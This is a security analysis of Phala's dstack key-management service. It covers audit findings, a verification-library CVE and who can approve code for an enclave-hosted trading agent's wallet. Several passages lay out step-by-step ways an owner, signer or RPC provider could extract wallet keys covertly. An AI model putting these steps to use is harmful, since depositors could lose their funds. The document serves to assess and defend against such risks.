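| The production image included a tool for remote commands from the host | Medium | Full control of the CVM, if the host could start the tool without changing the measurements | Removed it |
| The production image included login programs | Medium | A root shell, in combination with another flaw | Hardened the image |
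| The CVM followed links that the host placed in a shared folder | Medium | Fragments of kernel memory in error logs | Fixed the code |
| The check for debug mode read one bit of a byte | Medium | Nothing yet, because the other bits have no function so far | Checked the whole byte |
| The host could read containers' output by default | Low | Any secret that an application printed | Planned to turn this off |
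| The quote verifier ignored Intel's revocation lists | Low | Keys for a machine whose certificate Intel had withdrawn | Added the check |

The "Low" rating for the missing revocation check seems mild. Intel uses revocation lists to withdraw the certificates of machines it no longer vouches for. zkSecurity downloaded one and found entries dated 12 June 2025 that gave "Key Compromise" as the reason. A KMS that ignored the list could have kept sending keys to those machines. Zhou and Yin had proposed a software root of trust partly so that a service could cut off a compromised machine, but without this check dstack would not have acted on Intel's revocations.

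Phala's *dstack Security Audit*, the company's summary of the results, counts only 12 findings, with one fewer medium and one fewer low. It describes the firmware problem and several fixes but omits the finding that the KMS ignored compose hashes. Phala's *Security Audit Report* tells Phala Cloud customers that zkSecurity "independently validated" the platform's security. This claims too much for an agent that uses Cloud KMS, because the agent's keys depend on dstack-kms, which the auditors set aside for later, and on the backend that controls the release policy, which was outside their scope.

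### Reviews since 2025

zkSecurity's list of published reports, which runs to late June 2026, includes only one audit of dstack and no later audit of dstack-kms. The unconfirmed AI-run audit at NEAR One did cover the exchange of root keys between KMS nodes.

In January 2026 a researcher reported problems in how dstack's attestation code checks quotes. Phala says it has fixed all the findings it accepted, and that checks it used to leave to each user's policy are now mandatory. One improvement is that the code verifies the identity of the quoting enclave, the Intel program on each machine that signs quotes.

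Phala's verification library, dcap-qvl, previously lacked this check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22696* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the library downloaded Intel's signed description of the genuine quoting enclave but never verified the signature or enforced the rules that a quoting enclave must meet. OSV's *CVE-2026-22696*, from another such database, adds that the flaw affected every deployment that used the library to check SGX or TDX quotes, and that upgrading was the only remedy.

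zkSecurity had recommended separate audits of two components, dcap-qvl and dstack-kms. Seven months later, dcap-qvl turned out to have a critical gap. That doesn't mean that dstack-kms has one too, but it is a good reason to want the second audit as well. The concern extends to agents governed by contracts, because they use the same KMS software.

### Why a developer might accept this

With Cloud KMS, developers pay no blockchain fees and don't have to manage a separate wallet. The savings on fees are small, since Phala says a transaction on Base costs a fraction of a cent and suggests budgeting a few dollars for a first deployment on Ethereum.

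Speed is a better reason to let the operator decide which code gets keys. If a bug makes the trading agent lose money every minute, the developer can replace the code with one API call, or return to an earlier revision. A contract can be almost as quick if one person controls it, but then that person can release the keys without anyone else's approval. Phala suggests a seven-day delay on code updates as one way to limit this power. With that delay, the developer would have to stop the agent or let it keep losing money for a week.

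Mistakes are also easier to correct with Cloud KMS. Phala could fix a bad policy, and a customer who lost an API key could ask the company for help. By contrast, Phala warns that an error in transferring a contract to a new owner can leave an application permanently stuck on its current code. Phala's administrators can also stop any customer's CVM, which might be useful if the trading agent began to do harm and its developer couldn't be reached. However, the wallet depends on Phala staying in business. If Cloud KMS closed, any money still in the wallet at the agent's next restart might be inaccessible.

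Whether this trade-off is reasonable depends on whose money the agent holds. A developer who supplies all the money could already take it, so the main additional risks come from Phala and a stolen API key. If strangers deposit money, they also have to trust the developer, and they might not learn that someone had released the wallet key until the account was empty.

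## What the owner of an agent's contract can do under Phala's on-chain KMS

If the developer deploys the trading agent with `--kms base` or `--kms ethereum`, the list of approved versions is in a smart contract instead of Phala's backend, and every change to it is a public transaction that depositors can see. Phala still operates the shared KMS contract, which approves operating system images and KMS builds, but it can no longer approve a new version of the agent by itself. That power belongs to the owner of the agent's own contract, who can use it to take the agent's wallet.

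### The application contract

The developer creates the contract with a single transaction, which calls this function of the shared KMS contract:

`deployAndRegisterApp(deployer, disableUpgrades, allowAnyDevice, deviceId, composeHash)`

The call creates a new application contract and adds the agent's first version and first machine to the contract's lists. The contract's address becomes the agent's App ID, according to Phala's deployment guide, so an investor who knows the App ID knows where to find the rules for releasing the agent's keys. The choice of blockchain is permanent for the wallet because the services on Ethereum and Base hold different keys. An agent that moved from one to the other would start with an empty account.

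The contract stores these settings:

- `owner` is the address that can change all the others.
- `allowedComposeHashes` records the versions that may receive the agent's keys.
- `allowedDeviceIds` records the machines on which those versions may run. Each ID comes from an identifier of the server's TDX hardware, so a replacement server has a new one.
- `allowAnyDevice` turns off the check on machines. Phala advises against using it in production.
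- `requireTcbUpToDate` appears, from its name, to make the KMS refuse machines that lack current security fixes. It is among the functions that dmvt (2026), in *IAppAuthBasicManagement*, a proposed change to dstack's code, lists for the contract.

The developer's wallet signs the first transaction. After that, only the owner can add or remove versions or machines, change switches, or transfer the contract to a new owner. Phala's servers calculate the compose hash and device ID for the developer, but according to Phala they never write to the blockchain.

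When the agent boots, the KMS checks the agent's compose hash and machine against these settings before sending the keys. It queries the shared contract, which passes the query on to the application contract. The permission to receive keys is public on the blockchain, but the KMS only reads from the chain, so releasing the keys leaves no public trace.

### The covert upgrade

The public record is a response to a particular theft, which Zhou and Yin call the "stealthy deployer attack":

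1. A deployer runs harmless open-source code in an enclave, and users trust it with their private data.
2. The deployer asks the key service to accept an upgrade. The service has no reason to refuse, since the request comes from the application's owner.
3. The new version contains extra code that copies out all the data. The deployer doesn't announce it, and no blockchain records a request that went straight to the service.
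4. The deployer upgrades again, to a version without the extra code, and the evidence is gone.

All four steps are possible under Cloud KMS. To prevent this, Zhou and Yin adopt the principle that "every operation involving key authorization changes must be initiated on-chain". In dstack, the deployer can't get keys for the version in step 3 without first adding its hash to a public contract, and can't erase that transaction in step 4.

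They also write that stricter control over who may upgrade, such as a multisig, would not reduce the risk. This is overstated, because one honest signer can be enough to block a theft. Their point holds for users, who could not tell whether the signers had been honest.

Zhou and Yin expect their principle to make such applications as secure as existing smart contracts. But upgrading an ordinary smart contract puts the new code on the blockchain, where anyone can read it, while the owner of a dstack application publishes only a 32-byte hash. Outsiders can see that something has changed, but they can't tell what unless the owner also publishes the manifest and the programs it names, which the contract can't require.

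Oasis has a similar problem because its blockchain lets contracts hold confidential data. Someone could simulate an upgrade without sending it to the network and use the simulated code to read the data. Oasis' *UPUPSUpgradeable* prevents this by requiring the upgrader to announce the new code in one block and install it in a later one. Like dstack's rule, this guarantees a public trace but little time to react, since the next block may be only seconds away. dstack's rule also works only if the KMS is reading the real blockchain. If someone could give the KMS false data about what the contract lists, they could get the keys without a public transaction.

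### The owner takes the trading agent's wallet

Suppose the developer still owns the trading agent's contract through an ordinary wallet and decides to steal the deposits.

| Step | What the owner or the system does | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner adds a container to the manifest that requests `wallet/ethereum` and sends the key to the owner | Nothing |
| 2 | The owner calls `addComposeHash` with the new manifest's hash | A `ComposeHashAdded` event containing the hash |
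| 3 | The owner boots the new manifest on a listed machine under the agent's App ID | Nothing on the blockchain, but if the new version replaces the running agent, a public quote would show its hash |
| 4 | The KMS verifies the quote, reads the contract and sends the agent's signing key | Nothing |
| 5 | The added container obtains the wallet key and sends it out | Nothing, unless someone is watching the machine's network traffic |
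| 6 | The owner calls `removeComposeHash` and restores the original agent | A `ComposeHashRemoved` event |
| 7 | The owner spends the money from a laptop | A transfer out of the agent's account |

The system works as designed here. In step 4, the KMS derives the same signing key as before because the App ID has not changed and the contract allows the new version to receive the key.

Depositors have only the time between steps 2 and 5 to react, which is about as long as a CVM takes to boot. To save their money, they would need software that watches the contract and an agent that lets them withdraw within minutes. Step 7 can come much later. A thief might wait a year for more deposits while the agent runs its published code and produces valid quotes.

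Reading the contract's current settings would not reveal the theft either. Phala suggests that developers check the owner, the compose hash and the machine after a deployment, and all three would look normal after step 6. The function `allowedComposeHashes` only returns yes or no for a hash the caller supplies, so an investor who has never seen the malicious hash can't look it up. The investor has to read the contract's events from its creation onwards and get the manifest for every hash the owner ever added, including those later removed. If the owner can't produce a manifest, it is safest to assume that the wallet key has left the enclave.

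Even with the manifest, someone still has to read the code of every program it names. The guide *Verifying TEE Applications* describes a way to prove that a program was built from particular source code, but according to its Flashbots forum page, such a proof doesn't guarantee the code's quality.

### Changes that need no transaction

Some changes to the agent's behaviour are not recorded on the blockchain. Under one Phala guide's instructions, adding a new setting changes the manifest and needs a new approval, but changing an existing setting's value takes one API call and no transaction. These instructions are less strict than the guide's opening statement that only the contract owner can authorise updates to an application's settings. If the address for the trading agent's profits is a setting, a person with the developer's API key can therefore change it, and the contract's history will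 not show the change.

Container images are a bigger gap. Phala's assurance to developers that they "cannot sneak a new image under an old allowlisted hash" holds only if the manifest identifies each image by its hash, because of the flaw with image tags that zkSecurity found. Otherwise, a developer who controls the image registry could carry out the whole covert upgrade without a transaction by changing the program behind a tag, restarting the agent, collecting the keys and changing the program back. The sample manifest in Phala's guide to a first on-chain deployment identifies its image by a tag, `v0.1.5-full`, so a deployment that copies its format allows this kind of upgrade.

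When the owner adds a new version to the approved list, earlier versions stay on it. Lit Protocol relies on this in emergencies to return to an earlier version without asking its signers again. But the KMS will also keep giving keys to a version with a known flaw until the owner removes it, and somebody who controls a listed machine could boot that version to exploit it. Whether the leftover approval from an abandoned update is harmless depends on what the abandoned code does, though Phala's *Multisig and Governance* describes it as harmless.

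### Who can own the contract

The `owner` is only an address. It can belong to one person's wallet, or to another contract that has its own rules about who may use it. The proposal *TEE service governance and provisioning framework*, also on the Flashbots forum, argues that the choice should depend on the application, since some need only transparency and others need a vote on everything. For the trading agent, the options compare as follows:

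| Owner | Who can approve a version that exports the wallet key | Public warning before the KMS accepts it | Time to approve an urgent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wallet | One person, or a thief with that person's private key | None | Seconds |
| Multisig | The required number of signers | None guaranteed | Minutes to hours |
| Timelock with a multisig | The required number of signers | The delay, typically 24 to 72 hours | Time to collect signatures, plus the delay |
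| DAO | Whoever controls enough votes | The voting period, plus any delay | The same |
| None | Nobody | Not needed | No repair is possible |

By default, a single wallet owns the contract. This is safer than Cloud KMS, where a stolen API key was enough to take the agent's money, because a thief also needs the owner's private key to approve a new hash. But both secrets may be on the same laptop. Phala's command-line tool accepts the private key as an option or an environment variable, and Phala warns that either can leave a copy behind, for example in the shell history. Phala recommends transferring ownership of the contract to a multisig or timelock once the first deployment works.

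A multisig is a contract that acts only when enough of its signers agree. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, and approval from at least two thirds of them for any change. Lit Protocol requires two of four signers. An update then takes three phases. The developer sends the new manifest to Phala's backend, which returns its compose hash. The signers approve the hash on the blockchain. Finally, somebody tells the backend to proceed, and the agent restarts with the new code.

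The signers' protection is only as good as their checking. They see a 32-byte number, and the popular multisig tool Safe can't tell them what it stands for. Phala acknowledges that they are trusting the output of the first phase, which comes from its own backend. An intruder there could send them the hash of a manifest that leaks the wallet key, and signers who were expecting a bug fix might approve it. To catch this, each signer has to review the manifest and compute the hash independently. (Phala's guide to multisigs calls it a keccak256 hash, but its other documentation and zkSecurity's audit both give SHA-256, so a signer who follows the guide literally may get a different number.)

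The final phase of the update adds little protection, because the KMS accepts the new hash as soon as the signers' transaction goes through. The agent's own CVM keeps running the old version until someone completes the update, but anyone who can boot the new manifest on a listed machine can get the keys before that CVM restarts.

For production, Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* recommends making a timelock the owner of the shared KMS contract. A timelock is a contract that makes every action wait for a fixed period. A multisig can propose actions and carry them out after the delay, but nobody holds the administrator role, which could give those powers to others. Shortening the delay also requires waiting for the existing one to pass. An application contract can have the same kind of owner.

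With a 48-hour timelock, the malicious hash in the example would be public for two days before the KMS accepted it. Depositors couldn't veto it, but they could withdraw if the agent's code allows withdrawals and someone works out in time that the hash is suspicious. An owner who wants depositors' trust could publish the manifest when proposing the hash, so that depositors could treat any unexplained hash as a reason to withdraw. If the delay is longer than 14 days, the developer has to request a new code for the same manifest, because the one Phala issues for completing an update will have expired.

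The delay applies to withdrawing an approval as well as granting one. Phala's *Governance Operations* says that nobody can skip it, even in an emergency, because that would allow covert changes. If the trading agent's signers discovered that an approved version leaks its keys, they would have to wait three days for the KMS to stop serving it. Phala's reason is convincing for additions but much less so for removals. Removing a hash can't give anybody the keys, and the worst a malicious signer could do with a fast removal is keep the agent from restarting until the others add the hash again. A developer could write an owner contract that delays additions but lets signers remove hashes at once. Phala allows this, since it accepts any contract that can authorise new compose hashes.

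A DAO is an organisation whose members vote through a blockchain, usually with tokens that they can buy and sell. Each proposal names the agent's contract and contains the hash to approve. Voting spreads the power to approve a hash among more people, and the time it takes gives depositors some warning. However, most voters are less likely than a paid signer to read the code, and buying enough votes to approve a hash could be profitable if they cost less than the agent's wallet holds.

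Changing the owner does not undo anything the previous owner did. Phala recommends that the developer own the contract alone until the first deployment works, which is long enough to approve a version that leaks the wallet key, copy the key and remove the version's hash. The developer could then transfer the contract to a multisig of well-known people and still have a copy of the key. If the developer never removed the hash, the leaking version would also remain approved under the new owner. Signers who take over a contract should therefore check its history first, or start with a new contract and a new wallet.

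### An agent that nobody owns

A developer who wants to give up this power probably can't do so with `disableUpgrades`, the second argument of the function that creates the contract. Phala's command-line tool sets it to false. Setting it to true almost certainly freezes only the contract's code, not the agent's, because dstack's contracts use the OpenZeppelin library, where an upgrade means replacing the contract's own code. The owner could probably still call `addComposeHash` and take the wallet as before. A developer can easily test this by creating a spare contract with the flag set to true and trying to add a hash.

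The flag still matters, because an owner who can replace the contract's code can avoid the list of hashes. Phala deploys each application contract as a proxy, which keeps a permanent address and the stored settings but takes its rules from a second contract, the implementation. OpenZeppelin explains that in the UUPS design, which dstack's shared contract uses, the implementation also contains the code for switching to a new implementation and the rule for who may do it. If the application contract works in the same way, the trading agent's owner could switch to an implementation that accepts every compose hash. The KMS would then give the agent's keys to any program without a `ComposeHashAdded` event, so depositors need to watch for changes of implementation too.

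The owner can give up control of both the list and the contract only by giving up ownership. According to dmvt, dstack's application contract inherits its ownership functions from OpenZeppelin's `OwnableUpgradeable`, including `renounceOwnership`, which replaces the owner with the zero address, for which nobody has a private key. Transferring ownership to any other address that can't sign has the same effect. After either step, nobody can add a version or a machine, and nobody can replace the implementation if its upgrade rule requires the owner's approval. Setting `disableUpgrades` beforehand adds a second safeguard.

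An investor can't rely on the owner's address alone, though. dmvt proposed the change to help developers write their own application contracts, including ones that forward every query to a parent contract. Such a contract could report no owner while somebody still controls the parent, so the investor has to read the code of the application contract and any other contract it calls.

An agent without an owner loses more than new features:

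- Nobody can repair it. If the agent depends on a language model that another company provides, that company will probably retire the model one day. The agent could switch to a successor only if the developer had made the model's name a setting.
- Nobody can withdraw a bad version. If a researcher finds a flaw that leaks the wallet key, the KMS will keep giving keys to the flawed code.
- It can't move to an unlisted machine. If every listed server breaks or Phala retires them, the KMS will refuse to release the keys, and the wallet's money will be out of reach. The developer can list several machines in advance or turn on `allowAnyDevice` before leaving, but allowing any machine also helps an attacker who has learned to break a particular one.
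- Its security requirements can't change. If `requireTcbUpToDate` is on, the agent may be unable to restart once its server stops getting security fixes. If it is off, the agent may restart on a server with known weaknesses, and nobody can decide later that this has become too dangerous.

Although nobody can then approve new code for the agent, some people still have power over it. Whoever controls its machine can switch it off, and anyone with the API key can change the values of its settings. The owner of the shared KMS contract still decides which operating systems and KMS builds are acceptable.

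### Whether people should keep a way in

The argument for keeping an owner is strongest when something goes wrong. If a bug makes the trading agent buy high and sell low and there is no owner, the only remedy is to switch off the machine, which stops the losses but leaves the remaining money in a wallet that only the faulty code can use. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework* therefore proposes disaster recovery as a requirement: the system that supplies an application with its code and secrets must not make it harder to recover from bugs and outages. The argument is stronger still when an agent harms people other than its depositors, because those people never agreed to the risk.

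On the other hand, the larger the wallet grows, the more a criminal would gain by threatening the signers or stealing their keys, and a court or government could order them to approve a version that hands over the money. Once the signers can no longer approve new versions, nobody gains anything by pressuring them. Zhou and colleagues list censorship resistance among the needs that existing enclave systems don't meet. An agent without an owner is also easier to check, because an investor can examine the contract's history once, up to the day the owner left. If the agent has an owner, depositors have to watch for new hashes as long as their money is there.

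Whoever can repair the agent can also rob it, because the KMS can't distinguish a bug fix from a program that exports the key. A timelock doesn't change this, but it gives depositors time to leave before a new version takes effect. For most agents that hold other people's money, a multisig with a delay on new versions and no delay on removals seems better than having no owner. Giving up ownership makes more sense for a small program that does one simple thing, where reviewers have a realistic chance of finding every serious bug beforehand. An agent whose decisions come from a language model is a poor candidate, because nobody can test in advance everything it might do.

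The developer could keep a way to disable the agent without keeping access to its wallet. To do this, the developer would transfer the application contract to an owner contract that can only call `removeComposeHash`. The owner contract's signers could then prevent the agent from ever restarting, but could never approve a version that exports the key. A running agent already has its keys, so the removal would take effect only at the next boot, and somebody would also have to shut down the machine. The money would then be stuck unless the developer had written the agent to return all deposits before stopping and the agent still worked well enough to do so.

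## What the shared KMS contract and its operator can do

Even if nobody owns the trading agent's contract, Phala can change some of the rules under which the KMS releases the agent's keys. Those rules are in the shared KMS contract, of which Phala operates one copy on Ethereum and another on Base. The contract specifies which programs may hold the root key and which operating systems agents may run on. Whoever controls the contract can get the agent's wallet key without a signature from the agent's owner.

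### Who owns the contract

The contract stores the public half of the root key and the first node's quote, which together identify the key. It also lists the approved KMS builds, the machines they may run on and the approved operating system images, and it creates new application contracts.

Phala gives the contract's address as `0xd343a3f5593b93D8056aB5D60c433622d7D65a80` on Ethereum and `0x2f83172A49584C017F2B256F0FB2Dca14126Ba9C` on Base. According to Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS*, the owner on Base is a Safe multisig that Phala controls. Neither company's documentation gives this Safe's address, its signers, how many of them must agree, or any delay on their actions. Phala's documentation doesn't give the type of owner on Ethereum.

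An investor can look most of this up. The contract's `owner()` function returns the owner's address. If the owner is a Safe, its signers and threshold are public, and if it is a timelock, its delay is public too.

Phala advises other operators to use a multisig and a timelock in production, but this isn't evidence of how it runs its own contract. Phala describes both as optional, and the contract also works with one person's wallet as its owner. *Verifying TEE Applications* says that KMS updates need several signatures, which fits Lit Protocol's account, but it doesn't mention a delay.

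Lit Protocol concludes that no single party can change either its own contract's lists or the shared ones. For the shared contract, this is true of individuals, but if all of the Safe's signers work for Phala, that company can change the lists by itself.

### What the owner can change

Phala's deployment instructions list the functions that only the owner may call:

| Functions | What they change | How the owner could misuse them |
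|---|---|---|
| `addOsImageHash`, `removeOsImageHash` | Approved operating system images | Run agents on a system that leaks their keys, or stop them from restarting |
| `addKmsAggregatedMr`, `removeKmsAggregatedMr` | Approved KMS builds | Let a malicious program receive the root key |
| `addKmsDevice`, `removeKmsDevice` | Machines that may run a KMS | Let a copy of the root key go to a machine of the owner's choice |
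| `setKmsInfo`, `setKmsQuote`, `setKmsEventlog` | The published root public key and the evidence of how it was made | Mislead investors who check where an agent's keys came from |
| `setAppImplementation` | The code for application contracts | Give agents created later a contract with weaker rules |
| `setGatewayAppId` | The approved gateway, which passes web traffic to agents | Approve a gateway that records the traffic |

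The owner can also transfer the contract to someone else and replace its code.

Changing the root key published in the contract doesn't change the key that the nodes hold, so an existing agent keeps its wallet. But an investor who checks an agent's signature chain compares it with the published key. If the owner replaced that with a public key whose private half was on a laptop, keys made on the laptop would pass the check. The earlier published key remains in the blockchain's history, so a careful investor also checks whether the published key has ever changed.

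According to Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees*, the system is compromised if enough signers collude to reach the threshold. In that threat model, a timelock gives others a chance to notice, but they don't get that chance if the shared contract has no timelock.

### Approving an altered operating system

Suppose Phala's signers want the trading agent's money, or a thief has stolen enough of their keys to act for them. They could take it as follows:

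1. They build a version of dstack's operating system that sends any keys it receives to an outside server.
2. They add its hash to the shared contract with `addOsImageHash`.
3. They boot it on one of the agent's listed machines, under the agent's App ID.
4. The KMS verifies the quote. It finds the image on the shared list, and the compose hash and machine on the agent's own lists, so it sends the agent's signing key.
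5. The altered system sends the key out, and the signers remove the image from the list.

The agent's list of compose hashes doesn't protect against an altered operating system. The hardware and firmware measure the operating system as it boots, but the operating system itself calculates the compose hash and adds it to RTMR3. The KMS therefore accepts the compose hash only because it trusts the system that reported it. An altered system could report the trading agent's approved hash and then run different code. It could also report a different App ID and compose hash at the next boot, so one altered image could collect the keys of every agent that allows the machine.

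The list of machines is a better defence. A device ID is the SHA-256 hash of an identifier that belongs to the processor and its provisioning keys, so an altered operating system shouldn't be able to forge one. A thief with the signers' keys but no access to a listed server would fail at step 3. The list doesn't stop Phala, which hosts the agent, and it offers no protection if the agent's owner has turned on `allowAnyDevice`.

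The standard application contract can't refuse an image, because it has no list of images. But Phala lets developers write their own, and a custom contract could reject unfamiliar images if the query it gets from the shared contract includes the image's hash. The agent's owner would then have to approve every operating system update.

Outsiders would see the image's hash appear on the shared list and later disappear. They would be more likely to understand it than a compose hash. According to *Verifying TEE Applications*, dstack's operating system is open source and its builds are reproducible, so anyone can build each release and compare hashes. A hash that matches no release would be a serious warning, but without a delay, the warning might come only minutes before the theft.

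An attacker might not need an altered image. If the shared contract lists dstack's development image, which allows remote login, someone with the developer's API key might be able to move the trading agent to that image and read the wallet key without a transaction. Phala's interface has rules about switching between production and development images, but they are applied by Phala's backend, not the contract. An investor can check whether the contract lists the development image by passing the image's hash to the contract's `allowedOsImages` function.

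Keeping the operating system out of the compose hash also lets an agent that nobody owns get security fixes to its operating system. Phala can approve a new image without anyone having to change the agent's contract.

### Approving an altered KMS

The signers could approve an altered KMS that copies the root keys from an existing node and prints them, as an operator could under `auth-simple`. They would add its measurement with `addKmsAggregatedMr` and its machine with `addKmsDevice`, and boot it on an approved operating system. The printed keys would expose the wallets of all agents that use the same chain's service.

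In a deployment guide for Google Cloud, dstack (2026) explains that the existing node calls the contract's `isKmsAllowed` function, which checks that the operating system image, the KMS measurement and the machine all match exactly. Once the signers had the root keys, they could withdraw their approvals.

These checks keep strangers out, but a single owner controls all three lists. The agent's contract is not involved in the exchange, because the new node requests the root keys, not any application's keys. Giving up ownership of that contract, restricting it to one machine or writing a custom one would therefore make no difference. The signers do need an existing node that is running and reachable. That is an obstacle for a thief who has only the signers' keys, but not for Phala.

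The two approvals would be public, but the copying of the root key would not, because the existing node only reads from the blockchain. Outsiders can therefore see which builds were allowed to receive the key, but not how many nodes have it. Querying a node doesn't help much, since every node with a copy returns the same root public key.

Phala also has to approve a new measurement for every ordinary KMS upgrade, so outsiders need to distinguish a malicious build from a routine one, which is harder than it is for the operating system. *Verifying TEE Applications* describes building the KMS inside an enclave from a stated version of the source code, with a quote that records the result. dstack also publishes a hash of each released KMS container image and a record on Sigstore, a public service for checking where software came from.

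The contract lists a measurement of the whole KMS machine, including its manifest. According to dstack's guide, even a change to the start-up script produces a new measurement. To match a published container image to an approved measurement, an outsider needs the manifest and script that Phala used.

### Replacing the contract's code

The signers could also get the keys without altering the operating system or the KMS. The KMS sends its authorization requests for applications to the shared contract first, and this contract is a proxy whose code the owner can replace. New code could approve every request without calling the application contract.

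The KMS would then give the trading agent's keys to any manifest that used the agent's App ID, on any machine. The agent's own contract, including its lists, would not change.

In the normal upgrade procedure Phala describes, an operator deploys the new code as a separate contract and then drafts a governance transaction to switch to it. Both steps are public. The new code is also public, at least in compiled form, which makes this theft easier to reconstruct than one that leaves only a 32-byte hash. But if the owner can act without a delay, the signers could switch to the new code, collect the keys and switch back before anyone had read the code.

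### What Phala's backend cannot do

Phala tells developers that its cloud service can read an application contract but "cannot write to it", so an intruder in the backend can't approve new code for the trading agent.

Phala's backend and the owner of the shared contract are separate. The backend servers have no key that could sign for the agent's owner. The signers of a Safe control the shared contract on Base, and they presumably keep their keys elsewhere. An intruder who controlled all of Phala's web servers would still need those signers' signatures to control the contract. This protects developers, because under Cloud KMS the same intruder could have changed the release policy.

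This does not protect against Phala as a company, since Phala controls both the backend and the Safe. An altered operating system can report a compose hash that the agent's owner has already approved, and an altered KMS can skip the compose hash check. Neither requires writing to the agent's contract. A court seeking the trading agent's money could therefore order Phala's signers to help, even if the agent's owner had disappeared.

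Two of Phala's other statements go too far. Replacing the shared contract's code would get a new compose hash past the KMS without a signature from the application contract's owner, though Phala says that signature is the only way. Phala also operates an allowlist of operating system images, despite saying there is "no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle". Lit Protocol correctly includes that list among the checks an agent must pass.

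### How the KMS learns what the contract says

All of these rules depend on the KMS getting correct data from the blockchain. A KMS node doesn't store the blockchain, so it uses a helper program to query an RPC provider, a company or public service whose servers return blockchain data. dstack's guide offers two ways to do this.

In the direct mode, the provider runs the contract's function and returns the result to the KMS without proof that it is correct. Phala says blockchain consensus validates the query, so the result "can't be tampered with by any single party". That fairly describes the data stored in the contract, but not an answer from one server.

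Phala's threat model includes the risk that a malicious provider could make the KMS accept unauthorised code or reject authorised code. An accomplice with a TDX server could use the trading agent's App ID to boot a manifest that leaks keys, and the provider could tell the KMS that the compose hash, machine and operating system were all approved. The agent's history on the blockchain would contain no record of this.

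The accomplice could gain more by running an altered KMS. If the provider falsely returned "yes" for `isKmsAllowed`, an existing node would send the altered KMS the root keys. A KMS that relies on one provider in this way gives that provider roughly the same power as the owner of the shared contract, but the provider's use of it leaves no public record.

The other mode adds Helios, a light client, which checks a blockchain's data without storing all of it. Every block contains a state root, a single hash calculated from the contents of all accounts and contracts. To show that the trading agent's contract approves a certain compose hash, the provider must send that entry together with the other hashes needed to calculate the state root from it. Helios calculates the root and compares it with the one in the block. If the provider had changed "no" to "yes", the roots would not match. Helios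 then runs the contract's function itself on the data it has checked.

This also makes it less important who chooses the provider. In the guide's direct mode, the provider's address is in the KMS's measured start-up script, so the host can't change it without changing the measurement. In the light-client mode, the address is in a file that isn't measured, because it usually contains a secret access key. The host could substitute its own provider, but that provider could only withhold data, as long as Helios had a genuine block to check it against.

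Outdated answers are a subtler problem. If the trading agent's owner removes a version that leaks the wallet key, a provider that keeps serving yesterday's data could still cause the KMS to release the keys to that version. The proof would be valid because it shows what the contract contained at a particular block, so the light client must also check that the block is recent. Some delay is normal, and according to the guide, Helios can be a couple of minutes behind the chain.

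Phala recommends using several independent providers and says that the KMS "should verify" the blockchain's state across them, but this is advice to operators rather than a description of what the software does. Phala doesn't say in its threat model or its explanation of the on-chain mode whether its own nodes use a light client. The manifest of a production KMS would show whether they do, because Helios would have to be among the programs it starts.

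A light client also makes the KMS depend on a provider that can supply proofs. According to dstack's guide, the public server for Base's test network stopped supplying them after an upgrade on 20 April 2026. Helios could no longer check the contract, and new KMS nodes that relied on that server couldn't be set up. The guide tells operators to use a commercial provider instead. The KMS should refuse to release keys when a proof is missing, but an agent that restarted during such a failure would stay offline until someone fixed the problem.

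### Forking attacks on Phala's older network

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains and found new attacks on Phala, Ten and the Secret Network, all of which were in production use. The attack on Phala could get outdated answers from its earlier system, which ran confidential smart contracts in SGX enclaves.

A forking attack makes copies of the same program continue from different histories. Suppose an enclave starts in state *s*₀ and updates its state with a function *f* each time it gets an input. If it receives *i*₁ and then *i*₂, it should end in this state:

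*s*₂ = *f*(*f*(*s*₀, *i*₁), *i*₂)

An attacker who controls the machine can roll the enclave back by shutting it down after the first input and restarting it from an old copy of its disk. The enclave then processes *i*₂ as if *i*₁ had never happened and ends in *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂). The attacker can also clone the enclave by starting a second one with the same program and sending each a different input. SGX cannot distinguish two enclaves that run the same program on the same machine.

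The researchers attacked Phala by cloning contracts. An operator could run two instances of a contract with the same code and address, and choose which one answered each request. If a customer asked whether a payment had arrived, the operator could send the question to an instance that had never received a record of the payment. The blockchain's fixed ordering of transactions didn't prevent this, because the customer couldn't tell which instance had replied. The researchers reported the attack to Phala's developers and suggested countermeasures.

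dstack has a different design. Applications run in TDX virtual machines, and contracts on Ethereum and Base hold the release policy, so the attack on the old contracts doesn't carry over directly. The KMS also has very little to roll back. It stores root keys that don't change and reads the lists from the blockchain. Wilde and colleagues found that programs of this kind resist rollbacks, but that attackers can still clone them. A cloned KMS would calculate the same keys as the original, so the main danger is that its host would supply it with old blockchain data.

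The agents are more exposed. dstack deliberately allows several copies of an application to run under one identity. If the trading agent records its depositors' balances on its disk, a malicious host could start a second copy from yesterday's version of the disk, and a depositor who had since withdrawn could withdraw again. Recording the agent's state on a blockchain prevents this, but Wilde and colleagues point out that the agent can then work no faster than the blockchain. As a compromise, the trading agent could record only deposits and withdrawals there.

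### If Phala stops running the nodes

If Phala switched off all of its KMS nodes, the trading agent would keep running because its CVM already has its keys. At the next restart, it would have to request them again, and no node would respond. (In practice the agent might stop at once, since Phala also hosts it.) The contracts would remain on-chain and still list the agent as approved, but they don't contain the root key and can't force anyone to run a node.

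One working node would be enough to preserve the root key, as Zhou and colleagues note, but outsiders would need the shared contract owner's approval and an existing node to copy from before they could start a replacement. An orderly handover would therefore have to begin before the last node stopped. Phala would approve a successor's KMS, let it copy the root keys, and transfer the shared contract to the successor. The trading agent would keep its wallet, but its depositors would have to trust a new company.

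After a sudden bankruptcy, the best hope would be to restart one of the old nodes. Its encrypted disk would have to survive, along with whatever hardware or service supplied the key to that disk.

The agent's owner can't solve this by moving the agent to a different KMS, because a different root key gives a different wallet. Phala tells users moving an application between Ethereum and Base to deploy a new CVM, direct traffic and storage to it, and delete the old one. Before the deletion, the old version of the trading agent must also send its money to the new wallet. If nobody owns the agent, this is possible only if its approved code can already make the transfer.

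Phala could cause a similar problem while still operating if it removed an operating system image from the shared list, perhaps because of a security flaw. No agent on that image could then restart until someone moved it to another image.

dstack recommends spreading machines across regions and providers to protect against shutdowns. Extra copies of the trading agent don't help if they all depend on the same KMS, so different companies would have to run the KMS nodes too. With dstack's current copying method, each of those companies would have a complete copy of the root key on its hardware.

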